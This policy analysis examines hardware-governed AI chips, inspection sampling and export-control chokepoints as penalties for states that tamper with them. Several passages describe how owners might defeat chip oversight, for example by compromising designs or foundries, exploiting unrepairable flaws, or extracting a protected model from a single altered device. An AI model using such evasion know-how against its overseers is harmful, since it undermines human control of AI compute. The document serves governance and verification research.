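# Supply-chain dependence among chip-producing states as a penalty for tampering with governed AI chips

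## Governed AI chips, tampering, and the question of punishment

A governed AI chip has mechanisms that report or limit what its owner does with it, under rules that several states have agreed on. Researchers have proposed such chips as a basis for international agreements on advanced AI. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised processors, which, unlike software, are physical objects that inspectors can count and visit. A state that wanted to avoid the rules might tamper with governed chips by secretly altering the chip, its design or its manufacture so that it no longer reports its use or obeys the rules.

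An agreement that relies on governed AI chips has to settle what happens once a state's partners catch it tampering. This is hardest when the violator is a producer state, one whose firms design AI chips, make them, or supply an input that is hard to replace. No state makes an advanced AI chip alone, so even a producer state needs inputs from other producer states. These suppliers could respond to a violation with a cutoff, refusing or delaying goods, spare parts, servicing or software. Whether that prospect would deter anyone is uncertain. No such agreement exists, and much of the writing on AI agreements is about finding violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposed agreements but examines only the technical machinery of checking, and treats how to penalise violators as a separate matter.

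The Chip Security Act, a US bill, is the closest that current law-making comes to governed chips. It would require some way of verifying where exported AI chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. In mid-November 2026 it was still a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that representatives of the chip designer Nvidia had told him privately that they could do the tracking, which Nvidia's trade association had called "potentially infeasible". Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits at the buyer's site could count as a "chip security mechanism", so an exporter might comply without changing the chip. The bill would also be a US export rule over which other states had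 no say.

### How a governed chip would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more ambitious design for use between rival states. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the AI chip and its memory inside a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore record the computation and sign statements about it with a secret cryptographic key. Guarantee processors in many devices can combine their records, so a developer could prove that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model.

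If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a detection system wipes the key. In some versions it also blows microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which permanently ruins the chip. A device without its key can no longer sign valid statements, so the attempt leaves a trace.

States could use these devices in one of two ways. Under a verification agreement, the chip runs whatever its owner wants, and the owner uses the signed records to show others that the work stayed within agreed norms. Under a ruleset agreement, the guarantee processor blocks forbidden work, such as a very large training run that skips a required safety test. Only an agreed group of states acting together can change the rules.

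All of this remains some way off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies flexHEG verification as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. For on-chip metering, a closely related mechanism, it cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development and a further 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security.

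*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about any scheme in which the same chip both runs the AI work and checks it. Making such a chip more secure can mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which companies have commercial reasons to avoid. Without a major effort, perhaps including the replacement of millions of insecure chips, the chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair and that a determined owner can exploit. One hardware security expert interviewed for the paper said that security specialists had broken every hardware security module they had been able to obtain. The paper proposes using separate hardware that only does verification.

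### Why inspection needs a penalty behind it

The flexHEG proposal does not depend on a perfect enclosure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that, at least at first, nobody could assume the enclosure was tamper-proof against an owner with unrestricted access to the device. They propose a registry of chips from which inspectors would randomly select devices to check for signs of tampering. An agreement could do without the registry only if the enclosures were perfect, the built-in rules always held, and no ordinary chips were available for breaking the norms. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on the technology. Ansari, approaching the problem from engineering, similarly considers tamper-evident hardware the realistic aim. As in nuclear inspections, a state that attacked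 its own equipment would leave evidence that others could later find.

Tampering could happen during manufacture, at a secret data centre to which a state has diverted finished chips, or at a data centre that inspectors already know about. Aarne and Petrie write that a violator would have to alter a large number of chips to break a limit on AI development, but perhaps only one to get a copy of a powerful model out of the protected system.

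That difference matters for how well inspection works. At the factory, Aarne and Petrie suggest, examiners should take a small random sample of finished devices, say 1 in 1,000, and test and image them in detail. Suppose that a violator has compromised 1,000 devices. Each one has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of catching at least one is

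1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie give this figure correctly, but in the same footnote they mislabel the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, as the probability of catching none. (Here p is the sampling rate and n the number of compromised devices.) It is the probability of catching at least one.

The same formula gives roughly 10% for 100 compromised devices and 95% for 3,000. Sampling at this rate is therefore a reasonable defence against large-scale cheating but a weak one against the theft of a single model. These figures hold only if examiners recognise a compromised device when they inspect it. That is doubtful if the weakness lies in the approved design, because every device would then match the design exactly. Aarne and Petrie propose an international review of each design choice, or a new design that rival states draw up together.

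Besides sampling, Aarne and Petrie want cameras and resident inspectors from each major bloc at the factories, testing by someone other than the manufacturer, and random allocation of devices to customers. They expect that production would not be the weakest link even if these measures were implemented imperfectly. The nuclear record is also somewhat encouraging, though only by analogy. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear weapons, although an earlier and weaker system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

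But detecting a violation does not by itself punish the violator. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on detection and assume that "detectable attacks can then be deterred through various forms of retaliation". A verification agreement needs retaliation even if the hardware is flawless, because an owner can stop providing the records. Against a company or a chip-importing country, they mention blocking further chip sales, other sanctions and diplomatic pressure. For a state that helps run the agreement, the main threat is that the other states would also stop complying, leaving everyone in a more dangerous race. Based on a simple model of two blocs, they think this threat could be enough.

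Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts a distinction from Iklé's follow-up article between restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures return the injured states to the position they would have held with no agreement. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off. A violator that fears only restoration may decide that cheating is worth the risk, since it gains if undetected and loses little if caught.

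The collapse of a chip agreement would be mostly restorative in this sense, and might leave the violator with a head start, whereas a cutoff of chip inputs would be punitive. But Iklé was thinking mainly of military competition and was sceptical of economic penalties. He expected the injured state to find them hard to sustain, because it might value other long-term policies more than punishing a past evasion.

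### When the violator makes chips

Refusing to sell chips to a state that breaks a chip agreement is the obvious penalty, but it achieves little if the state's own firms design or manufacture them.

Such a state also has better opportunities to cheat. Ansari observes that physical attacks on individual chips do not scale, even for a government with specialised laboratories, because working on thousands of devices one by one is economically implausible. The more serious threat from a nation-state is compromise at the design, packaging or foundry stage, which would affect an entire production run. An importing country has no access to those stages, but a producer state may have the designers, the factory or both within its jurisdiction, along with legal powers over the staff.

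A country that can produce chips independently could also make them without the protections. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nothing in the hardware would prevent this, though they expect other countries to have time to react. They add in a footnote that no single state now has a full domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and that states might deliberately keep production shared between blocs. Using supply-chain dependence as a penalty relies on no state having a full supply chain of its own, but they do not explain who would withhold what from whom.

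This penalty is hard to impose because the dependence runs in both directions. A supplier state that withholds machines or materials loses the sales, and it may itself need the violator's chips, software or military protection. It also has to decide that the violation concerns it. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian states showed little interest in doing the same with Iraq. States that a violation does not endanger may not join a coalition to punish it, especially when joining would mean giving up trade they depend on.

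### Dependence as a source of power

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, sets out a theory of how states turn economic ties into pressure. Its title has become the usual name for using control over a central point in an economic network to watch or coerce others. In their account, firms look for scale and low transaction costs, and newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections, so over time a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. Leaving a hub is hard because a rival has to persuade many users to move at once.

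A state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can gather information from what passes through the hub, which is called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few observers could watch the occupants. It can also deny others the use of the hub, which is called the chokepoint effect. In a chip agreement, the panopticon effect might help to expose tampering, for example through records of who ordered which equipment. A cutoff would rely on the chokepoint effect.

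A state can achieve either effect only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it, such as a law that lets the government order a firm to stop supplying a customer. Farrell and Newman give two examples. SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that served some 11,000 financial institutions by 2016, let the United States and its allies both watch payments and shut countries out, so long as they agreed with one another. The United States could gather information over the internet by itself, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off.

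The condition about agreement also applies to chips, whose hubs lie in several countries. Farrell and Newman expect that states may have to coordinate when control is spread out like this. They also think only the United States, the European Union and, increasingly, China enjoy the full benefits of weaponized interdependence, though others may still be able to play a disruptive role. So the theory does not straightforwardly favour a small supplier state facing a large violator. Farrell and Newman did not test the theory on chips, and they called their evidence on supply chains "anecdotal".

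In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner warns against seeing the phenomenon everywhere. Using a hub for coercion can also make it less effective over time. China appears to have got its way when it withheld rare-earth exports from Japan in 2010, but this weakened its ability to coerce in the long term.

The distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability in *Power and interdependence* (Keohane and Nye, 2012), first published in 1977, helps in judging how much a cutoff would hurt. Sensitivity is the harm an outside change does in the short run, before the affected state alters its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the state has adjusted. A chip factory that loses its only source of a chemical may be unaffected for months if its storerooms are full, yet be highly vulnerable if nobody else can make the chemical. If another supplier could step in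 within weeks, a factory with empty storerooms would be highly sensitive but hardly vulnerable.

Keohane and Nye also expected dependence to be largely mutual, and lopsided networks to even out as new hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman reply that the lopsidedness lasts. The chip supply chain partly supports both views, since its hubs are few and hard to replace, but the states that hold them need one another. Three positions on punishing a producer state are possible. One is that supplier states could punish the violator by withholding inputs that it cannot replace quickly. Another is that its allies would never do this, because they rely on the violator's technology and protection and would expect to suffer more than it did. The third is that the real penalty would come from exposure itself, as customers who no longer trusted the violator's chips bought elsewhere.

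## Which states an AI chip depends on

The Rubin GPU is the processor in Nvidia's current Vera Rubin systems, which began shipping in volume in the quarter to October 2026. Each Rubin has two silicon dies with a total of 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. It carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. An American firm designs the Rubin, a Taiwanese firm makes it on Dutch machines with Japanese materials, and most of the memory comes from South Korea.

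The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, an analysis of a US-led chip alliance, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region has over 65% of the world market. A cutoff at one of these points works only if the violator has no substitute and the supplier's government has the legal power to stop the sale.

### From design to finished module

Nvidia's engineers design the chip with electronic design automation software. US firms such as Synopsys control most of these tools. Elcano names Siemens as a European supplier but gives no market shares. Siemens is German, but it is a weaker substitute than that suggests, because its chip-design business grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company it bought in 2017. Customers might also lose the use of software they had already installed. BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, clarified in December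 2024 that its controls cover certain software keys, which customers need to run such tools.

The next step is lithography, in which a machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where light strikes it. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and can make chips down to the generation the industry calls 7 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light and are used for generations from 5 nm down, including Rubin's 3 nm process.

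The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine in the world, about 70 a year, and its only competitor in DUV immersion is Nikon of Japan. These figures come from Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which is based on interviews with former US and Dutch officials. ASML has critical suppliers in Germany. Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors, which consist of hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. Trumpf makes the laser that strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000 °C, so that they give off EUV light.

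Canon, another Japanese firm, has invested for years in nanoimprint, a method that stamps patterns onto the wafer, but it has not solved the problem of the stamps wearing out. Dylan does not estimate how long a rival would need to catch up with ASML, but EUV cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written in early 2023, judged that the DUV machines of SMEE, China's leading lithography firm, were more than 15 years behind the Dutch and Japanese state of the art. Owners of ASML's machines also need its engineers, who work alongside the machines and have skills that can be learned only by experience, so the Dutch could withhold servicing as well as new machines.

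Elcano and CSIS both describe Japan as the leader in ultra-pure chip materials, including photoresist and wafers. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes ABF, an insulating film layered into the board under a finished AI chip. Japanese firms also dominate the markets for equipment that applies and develops photoresist and for electron-beam tools that make photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Neither analysis gives Japan's market share for the materials or an estimate of how long replacing them would take, so the evidence for a Japanese chokepoint is less precise than the evidence on ASML.

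TSMC, in Taiwan, then fabricates the processor. It had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 73%. Both figures include older and simpler chips, so they probably understate how much AI depends on TSMC. Epoch AI counts TSMC's wafers to track the advanced wafers used in AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. A buyer that switched from Nvidia to another of these American designers would still need TSMC's factories.

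Samsung and Intel are the nearest substitutes for TSMC. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had chips from their 2 nm processes on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* adds that Samsung has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain and that shortages may push more customers towards both firms. But Samsung was still trying to raise the proportion of working chips from its 2 nm process, and TSMC's contract business is about twelve times as large as Samsung's. Nvidia would also have to adapt its design to the new factory's process. Because Intel is American, it would be some help to the United States if Taiwan cut off supplies, but not to a violator that Washington was also trying to punish.

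TSMC packages the processor and memory side by side on a common base, using a process called CoWoS. Nvidia is expanding packaging with the American firm Amkor and Taiwan's SPIL. Much of the remaining assembly also takes place in Taiwan, where Nvidia has more than 500 partners and gets rack components from 25 factory sites. Getting wafers from a company other than TSMC would therefore not end the dependence on Taiwan.

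South Korea dominates the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). (The total exceeds 100% because of rounding.) Moon (2026) cites industry estimates that put SK hynix's share of the HBM order for Rubin at 60–70% and Samsung's at 25–30%, with Micron supplying the small remainder.

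The balance between the two Korean firms has since shifted. SK hynix had trouble getting its newest memory approved, and the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook it in HBM revenue in the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The same article cites a UBS forecast that Samsung will account for 41% of HBM shipments in 2027 and SK hynix for 39%, so Korean firms would still supply about 80%. Micron is a real substitute, and according to TrendForce it began mass production for Vera Rubin in early 2026. But its HBM business would have to grow more than fivefold to cover the whole market.

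Current expansion plans give a rough minimum for how long it would take to replace these suppliers. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on Counterpoint's research, says that major new memory factories will not start production until 2028. In November 2026 the Taiwanese firm Kinsus agreed to increase the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's package boards to more than 3.5 times the present level. It expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and reach the full increase in the third quarter of 2028. These are established firms expanding a business they already know, so a newcomer would presumably take longer, and in lithography much longer.

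### US technology inside foreign factories

The same suppliers depend on the United States. Chip factories build circuits by depositing thin films on a wafer and etching parts of them away, and they inspect the result after many steps. US companies are the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of equipment for this work. When the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, it identified 11 types of advanced equipment that it thought had no foreign substitute.

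TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix all use American tools. The October 2022 rules would have interrupted supplies to Taiwanese and South Korean plants in China, so Washington gave the plants' owners one-year authorisations to keep buying the equipment. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace US equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The estimate covers only China and is nearly four years old, but it suggests that the United States might need the Dutch and Japanese governments to join a cutoff before it could hurt a violator for long, unless it could control Dutch and Japanese exports itself.

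ASML's dependence on the United States is easier to trace. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, from more than 450,000 components. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops the electron-beam tools that find tiny defects in wafers, and ASML's largest research base outside Europe is in Connecticut. US export rules apply to everything on US territory, whoever owns it, so the United States could stop the light sources from leaving San Diego without any special rule for foreign goods.

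Dylan also points out that ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The department had funded early research on the technology, and after Congress cut the money in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML got a licence through that consortium, while tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought the leading American lithography company, which also held a licence, and became the only lithography firm with access to the US patents. It is unclear how much power the licence gives Washington today, since US patents generally last 20 years from filing and those from the 1990s should have expired. The factory in San Diego looks like the stronger source of leverage.

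### How US law reaches foreign goods

The United States can also control goods that never enter its territory. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, a seller can need a licence only if the item is "subject to" US jurisdiction. Whether the seller does need one then depends on the item, its destination and its user. BIS's *Part 734*, as in force in April 2026, sets out two main ways a foreign-made item can fall under US jurisdiction.

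The de minimis rule applies to an item if the controlled US parts in it, together with any US software sold with it, make up more than a set share of its value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few countries under US embargo or terrorism controls. For example, the rule would apply to a $100 million Dutch machine containing $20 million of controlled US parts if it were shipped to Iran, but not if it were shipped to Taiwan.

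For some goods the limit on US-origin content is zero. Specified kinds of chipmaking equipment come under US jurisdiction if they contain even one US-origin chip of a listed type and are going to China, Macau or certain other countries. A zero limit also applies to some less advanced lithography machines if the buyer will use them to make advanced chips, unless the exporting country has put the machines on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in 2024, after the US had used the rule on ASML.

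The foreign direct product rule depends on how an item was made, so it can apply to an item that contains no US parts. It covers goods made directly with specified US technology or software. It also covers goods from a foreign factory if the factory, or a "major component" of it, is itself a direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) confirms that equipment involved in any stage of production counts as essential. A single American etching machine could therefore bring a factory's goods under the rule, even if the factory has hundreds of other tools.

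Take a hypothetical case in which Taiwan is the violator and the United States wants to stop SK hynix from selling HBM to a Taiwanese packaging company:

1. A Korean firm made the memory in South Korea, so the rules for US-origin goods do not apply.
2. The memory contains little or no controlled US content, so it is under the 25% limit and the de minimis rule does not apply either.
3. SK hynix's factory uses an etching machine based on listed US technology. The machine is a major component of the factory, so the memory meets the product test of the foreign direct product rule.
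4. Washington puts the Taiwanese company on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face extra export restrictions, with a label known as footnote 1. SK hynix knows who its customer is, so the sale meets the user test as well.
5. SK hynix now needs a US licence, which BIS can refuse.

BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) lists twelve versions of the rule, each with its own combination of technology, products and destinations. Two versions for chipmaking equipment, which BIS created in December 2024, are broader than the memory example. They cover specified foreign-made equipment that merely contains a chip or other item from a factory with US technology. Since most advanced chip factories have American tools and most complex machines contain chips, few modern chipmaking machines can fall outside that test.

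BIS wrote the chip versions mainly with China in mind. The version for advanced AI chips generally does not cover sales to close US allies unless the buyer's parent company is in China or a similarly restricted country. To punish an ally for a violation, Washington would have to put that state's firms on the Entity List or write a new version. Neither would be legally difficult. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department created new versions in 2022 under powers that Congress had already given it. BIS can also tell an individual company that its foreign-made goods fall under one of the rules. It may do so orally if written notice follows within two working days.

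Under the regulations, however, compliance does not release anyone from duties under foreign law. If Seoul ordered SK hynix to keep supplying Taiwan, the company would have to disobey one government or the other. Its need for American tools gives it a strong commercial reason to obey Washington, but that reason would weaken if SK hynix found other toolmakers.

### What the other governments can stop

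These rules do not help a supplier state when the United States is the violator, and Washington could use them against the states trying to punish it. Those states would need powers of their own. Farrell and Newman's two preconditions, jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it, are a good way to compare these states.

The Netherlands has jurisdiction over ASML's headquarters and final assembly, but the United States controls the supply of light sources and Germany controls the supply of mirrors and lasers. The Dutch government has used export controls effectively against China. It stopped licensing exports of EUV machines to China in 2019, required licences for advanced DUV immersion machines from 2023, and revoked some of those licences in January 2024.

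It is less clear that Dutch law would work against the United States. A Dutch trade lawyer interviewed by CSIS named three possible sources of authority:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement between some 40 states, leaves each member to decide whether to approve a sale. Its list covers EUV machines but not DUV immersion ones, and any change needs consensus, which Russia has said it will block.
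- The EU's dual-use regulation covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Under Article 4, Dutch ministers can require a licence for unlisted goods connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, without a vote in parliament or the EU Council.
- The Dutch parliament can pass a law of its own.

Article 4 might even apply to the United States, which openly uses supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. But to invoke it, the Dutch government would have to treat its main military ally's nuclear programme as a proliferation concern. Article 9 of the same regulation lets a member state restrict goods on grounds of public security, but only unlisted goods, and EUV machines are listed. Most listed goods can be exported to the United States under a general EU authorisation that the Dutch cannot change alone. The Netherlands might therefore need a new law, which could cause a dispute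 with the EU.

Bradford, Li and Waxman write in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that the US executive can impose export controls largely by itself, whereas the EU depends mostly on national measures while trying to build a common strategy. So by Farrell and Newman's second test, the United States is much better equipped than the Netherlands.

Japan meets the first precondition well, since the leading chip-materials companies are Japanese and do much of their production at home. It meets the second because the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the trade ministry require export licences on security grounds. The United States is in Japan's most trusted category of destinations, but the government can change a country's category. There is at least a precedent for using the law against another US ally, since Japan removed South Korea from the most trusted category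 in 2019 after tightening controls on three chipmaking chemicals.

Taiwan probably has the strongest physical jurisdiction of the four, because most of TSMC's advanced factories are on the island, although TSMC is now also building in the United States. The Foreign Trade Act lets the government require permits for "strategic high-tech commodities". Taiwan has used its authority over chips mostly in cooperation with the United States, and it publicly promised to help enforce the foreign direct product rule of October 2022. In principle, it could use the same permit system that can block chips from going to China to block shipments to Nvidia. Taiwan has never tried this against the United States, on which it relies for its defence.

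South Korea has jurisdiction over SK hynix and Samsung, though both also have memory plants in China. Its Foreign Trade Act requires licences for strategic goods, and a separate law on industrial technology requires approval before firms export certain technologies the state has designated as core. Like Japan, South Korea places the United States in its most trusted category, so it would have to revise that status or find another legal basis before cutting off HBM exports there.

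All four governments therefore have some jurisdiction over a hub and some laws for stopping exports, so a cutoff is possible. But they designed those laws to keep sensitive goods away from hostile states and weapons programmes. Using them against an ally that tampered with AI chips would be awkward, unless the agreement required its members to create a suitable legal power.

China depends on foreign lithography, and its chipmakers are much smaller than the leaders. The memory maker CXMT, for instance, has 9% of the market for DRAM, the memory used to build HBM. But China accounts for 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and almost 90% of its refining, and it has a near monopoly on heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets. In 2023 it imposed export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, and in 2025 it extended its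 rare-earth controls. Elcano expects some dependence on Chinese refining to last at least a decade, even if other countries build alternatives. China also has no alliance with the United States to protect, so it has less reason than the other supplier states to hold back.

The table shows what each state could withhold and the main obstacle to doing so.

| Supplier state | What it could deny | Who would feel it most | Main obstacle |
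|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design software, etching and deposition tools, EUV light sources, and foreign goods made with US technology | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan, China | Dutch and Japanese firms might replace some tools; US designers need the same foreign factories |
| Netherlands | EUV and DUV immersion machines, parts and servicing | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States | Needs US light sources; EU law complicates a cutoff of the United States |
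| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for EUV machines | The Netherlands directly, then every advanced chipmaker | Would stop ASML's sales to everyone, not only to the violator |
| Japan | Photoresist, wafers, packaging film, mask-making tools | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States | Would have to downgrade a trusted ally |
| Taiwan | Advanced fabrication and packaging | The United States | Needs US tools and military protection |
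| South Korea | HBM | The United States, Taiwan | Needs US tools; Micron is a partial substitute |
| China | Refined rare earths, gallium, germanium | Japan, the United States, Europe | Needs foreign chipmaking equipment |

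## The argument that supplier states could make a violator pay

Every state in the table, including the United States, lacks at least one input needed to make advanced AI chips by itself. Suppose American officials secretly arranged a weakness in a governed chip to train a forbidden model. They would still want next year's chips, because a lead in AI will not last long on ageing hardware. Most of those chips and their memory would have to come from Taiwan and South Korea. If either refused to supply them, the United States would start to lose the advantage it had cheated to get. Either supplier could do this without matching American power in general, as long as it controlled something the United States could not replace in time.

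### Attacks that also harm the attacker

A state might hold back even if nobody threatened it. Joseph Nye, the political scientist who wrote *Power and interdependence* with Keohane, uses the term entanglement for ties that make a successful attack harm the attacker as well as the victim. His main example is from 2009, when the Chinese army urged its government to sell off dollar reserves to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that the sale would also cost China heavily, and the government decided against it.

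Nye was writing about cyberattacks, where entanglement has the advantage of working even if the victim cannot identify the attacker. Brantly (2018), in *Conceptualizing Cyber Deterrence by Entanglement*, lists the difficulty of identifying attackers among the reasons ordinary deterrence has had limited success in cyberspace.

The argument from entanglement applies only partly to chips. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would hurt China by damaging a major trading partner, whether or not Washington responded. Tampering with a few thousand chips would not damage anything the violator relies on. TSMC's factories would keep running and ASML's engineers would keep servicing its machines unless a government stopped them. Tampering might still hurt the violator in other ways, for example if customers lost trust in its chips. But a government has to choose to impose a cutoff, so entanglement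 is not a substitute for a supplier's willingness to act.

Nye is also less confident about deterring acts that fall short of force, as tampering would. He discusses China's theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, and China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. By September 2015, with Washington threatening economic sanctions, China had accepted a distinction between commercial and other espionage that it had previously rejected. Nye leaves open whether the theft itself declined. The case is a fairly close parallel to chip tampering, with a great power cheating in secret for technological gain and facing an economic penalty. China's shift is encouraging, but a chip agreement would need to change what a state did in its factories as well as its official position.

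### Irreplaceable inputs and war over Taiwan

Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that what states trade matters more than how much they trade, although much research on trade and war measures the amount. Russia sold a great deal of energy to Europe before 2022 but still invaded Ukraine, and it found other buyers with manageable disruption. In their view, a country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is much more vulnerable than one that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics.

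*Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) similarly argues that a small trade flow in military supplies can be strategically important if it contains a certified component with no near-term substitute. Certification could also matter for governed chips, because inspectors would presumably have to approve any replacement part, which would leave fewer usable suppliers. However, a violator that had given up on the agreement would not wait for their approval.

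Pham and Scholten are mainly concerned about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they argue, China would have a reason to seize its factories. But the factories also depend on foreign suppliers, which China would not capture. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

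Their underlying study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), uses qualitative comparative analysis to compare international crises that escalated with those that did not. In this method, researchers record which conditions hold in each case, such as whether the two states trade through complex supply chains, and look for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. Pham and Scholten find that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole, and they illustrate the mechanism with a case study of chips in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. Because the method does not produce an effect size as a regression does, the study cannot show how much a particular chokepoint lowers the chance of war, let alone the chance of tampering.

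The reasoning about irreplaceable inputs applies to tampering as well as war. A violator that lost access to ASML could not get EUV machines by force, because the necessary skills are spread across firms in several countries. The rest of the reasoning applies less well to tampering. An invasion of Taiwan would be public and would disrupt chip production whatever other governments decided, whereas tampering would be secret and would leave production intact. The captured factories would also be of little use to an invader, but a state that had secretly trained a powerful model would still have it after a cutoff, even if its lead then faded.

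Pham and Scholten think the deterrent could extend to measures short of war, such as a blockade of Taiwan. Governments would have to make clear which acts would bring retaliation and which reversals they would reward. A chip agreement could specify both. But Pham and Scholten expect the effect to be strongest against full-scale conflict, and their study of crises does not test whether the deterrent would prevent secret cheating.

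### Several suppliers, each able to act

Shutting a country out of SWIFT took agreement among allies, but a single government could cut off a violator's supply of some chip inputs. The Netherlands, for example, could stop a violator from buying new EUV machines whatever Japan and South Korea decided. A violator would therefore have to keep several governments content at once.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Imagine five suppliers, each able to do serious harm alone and each with a 20% chance of punishing a violation. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is

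1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67,

or about 67%. Real governments would not decide independently. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all rely on American protection, so if the United States were the violator, the same fear might hold all of them back. In the extreme case where the five suppliers either all act or all do nothing, the chance is only 20%. Each might also wait for another to bear the cost of the lost sales. Numbers help most when the suppliers depend on the violator for different things, which is one reason why China's control of refined rare earths could matter in a case against Washington.

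Several writers believe that smaller suppliers have real power. Bradford and colleagues write that ASML gives Europe "great leverage" in chip supply chains. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, describes ASML's machines as a possible "weapon" for denying any country advanced AI chips. She also suggests that small coalitions of countries with different specialities could spread leverage evenly enough to deter coercion by a superpower. But Bradford and colleagues mention ASML to explain why Europe matters in a contest between the United States and China, and Liu is outlining a research project. They don't examine whether a European government would be willing to cut off the United States. Ghori, in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*, thinks Dutch leverage over Washington comes from the possibility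 of relaxing controls on China, which would not require cutting off American customers.

### Starting with a small penalty

A government unwilling to risk a complete cutoff might still impose a milder penalty. Suppose inspectors find altered guarantee processors from a Taiwanese factory, and the Dutch government has the legal powers to respond. It could begin by taking months over export licences that it normally grants in weeks. If Taiwan refused a further inspection, the Dutch government could stop ASML's engineers from servicing some of the factory's machines, and later all of them. It could then block sales of new machines. The last step would be a complete cutoff, including spare parts and software.

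Escalating in steps has advantages over a single drastic penalty. The first steps do the supplier little harm, so the threat to take them is easier to believe. The supplier can also respond to suspicious but inconclusive evidence without committing itself to a full break, and it can reverse each step if the violator cooperates. However, a slow start gives the violator time to build up stocks, and a determined violator may tolerate a few late licences.

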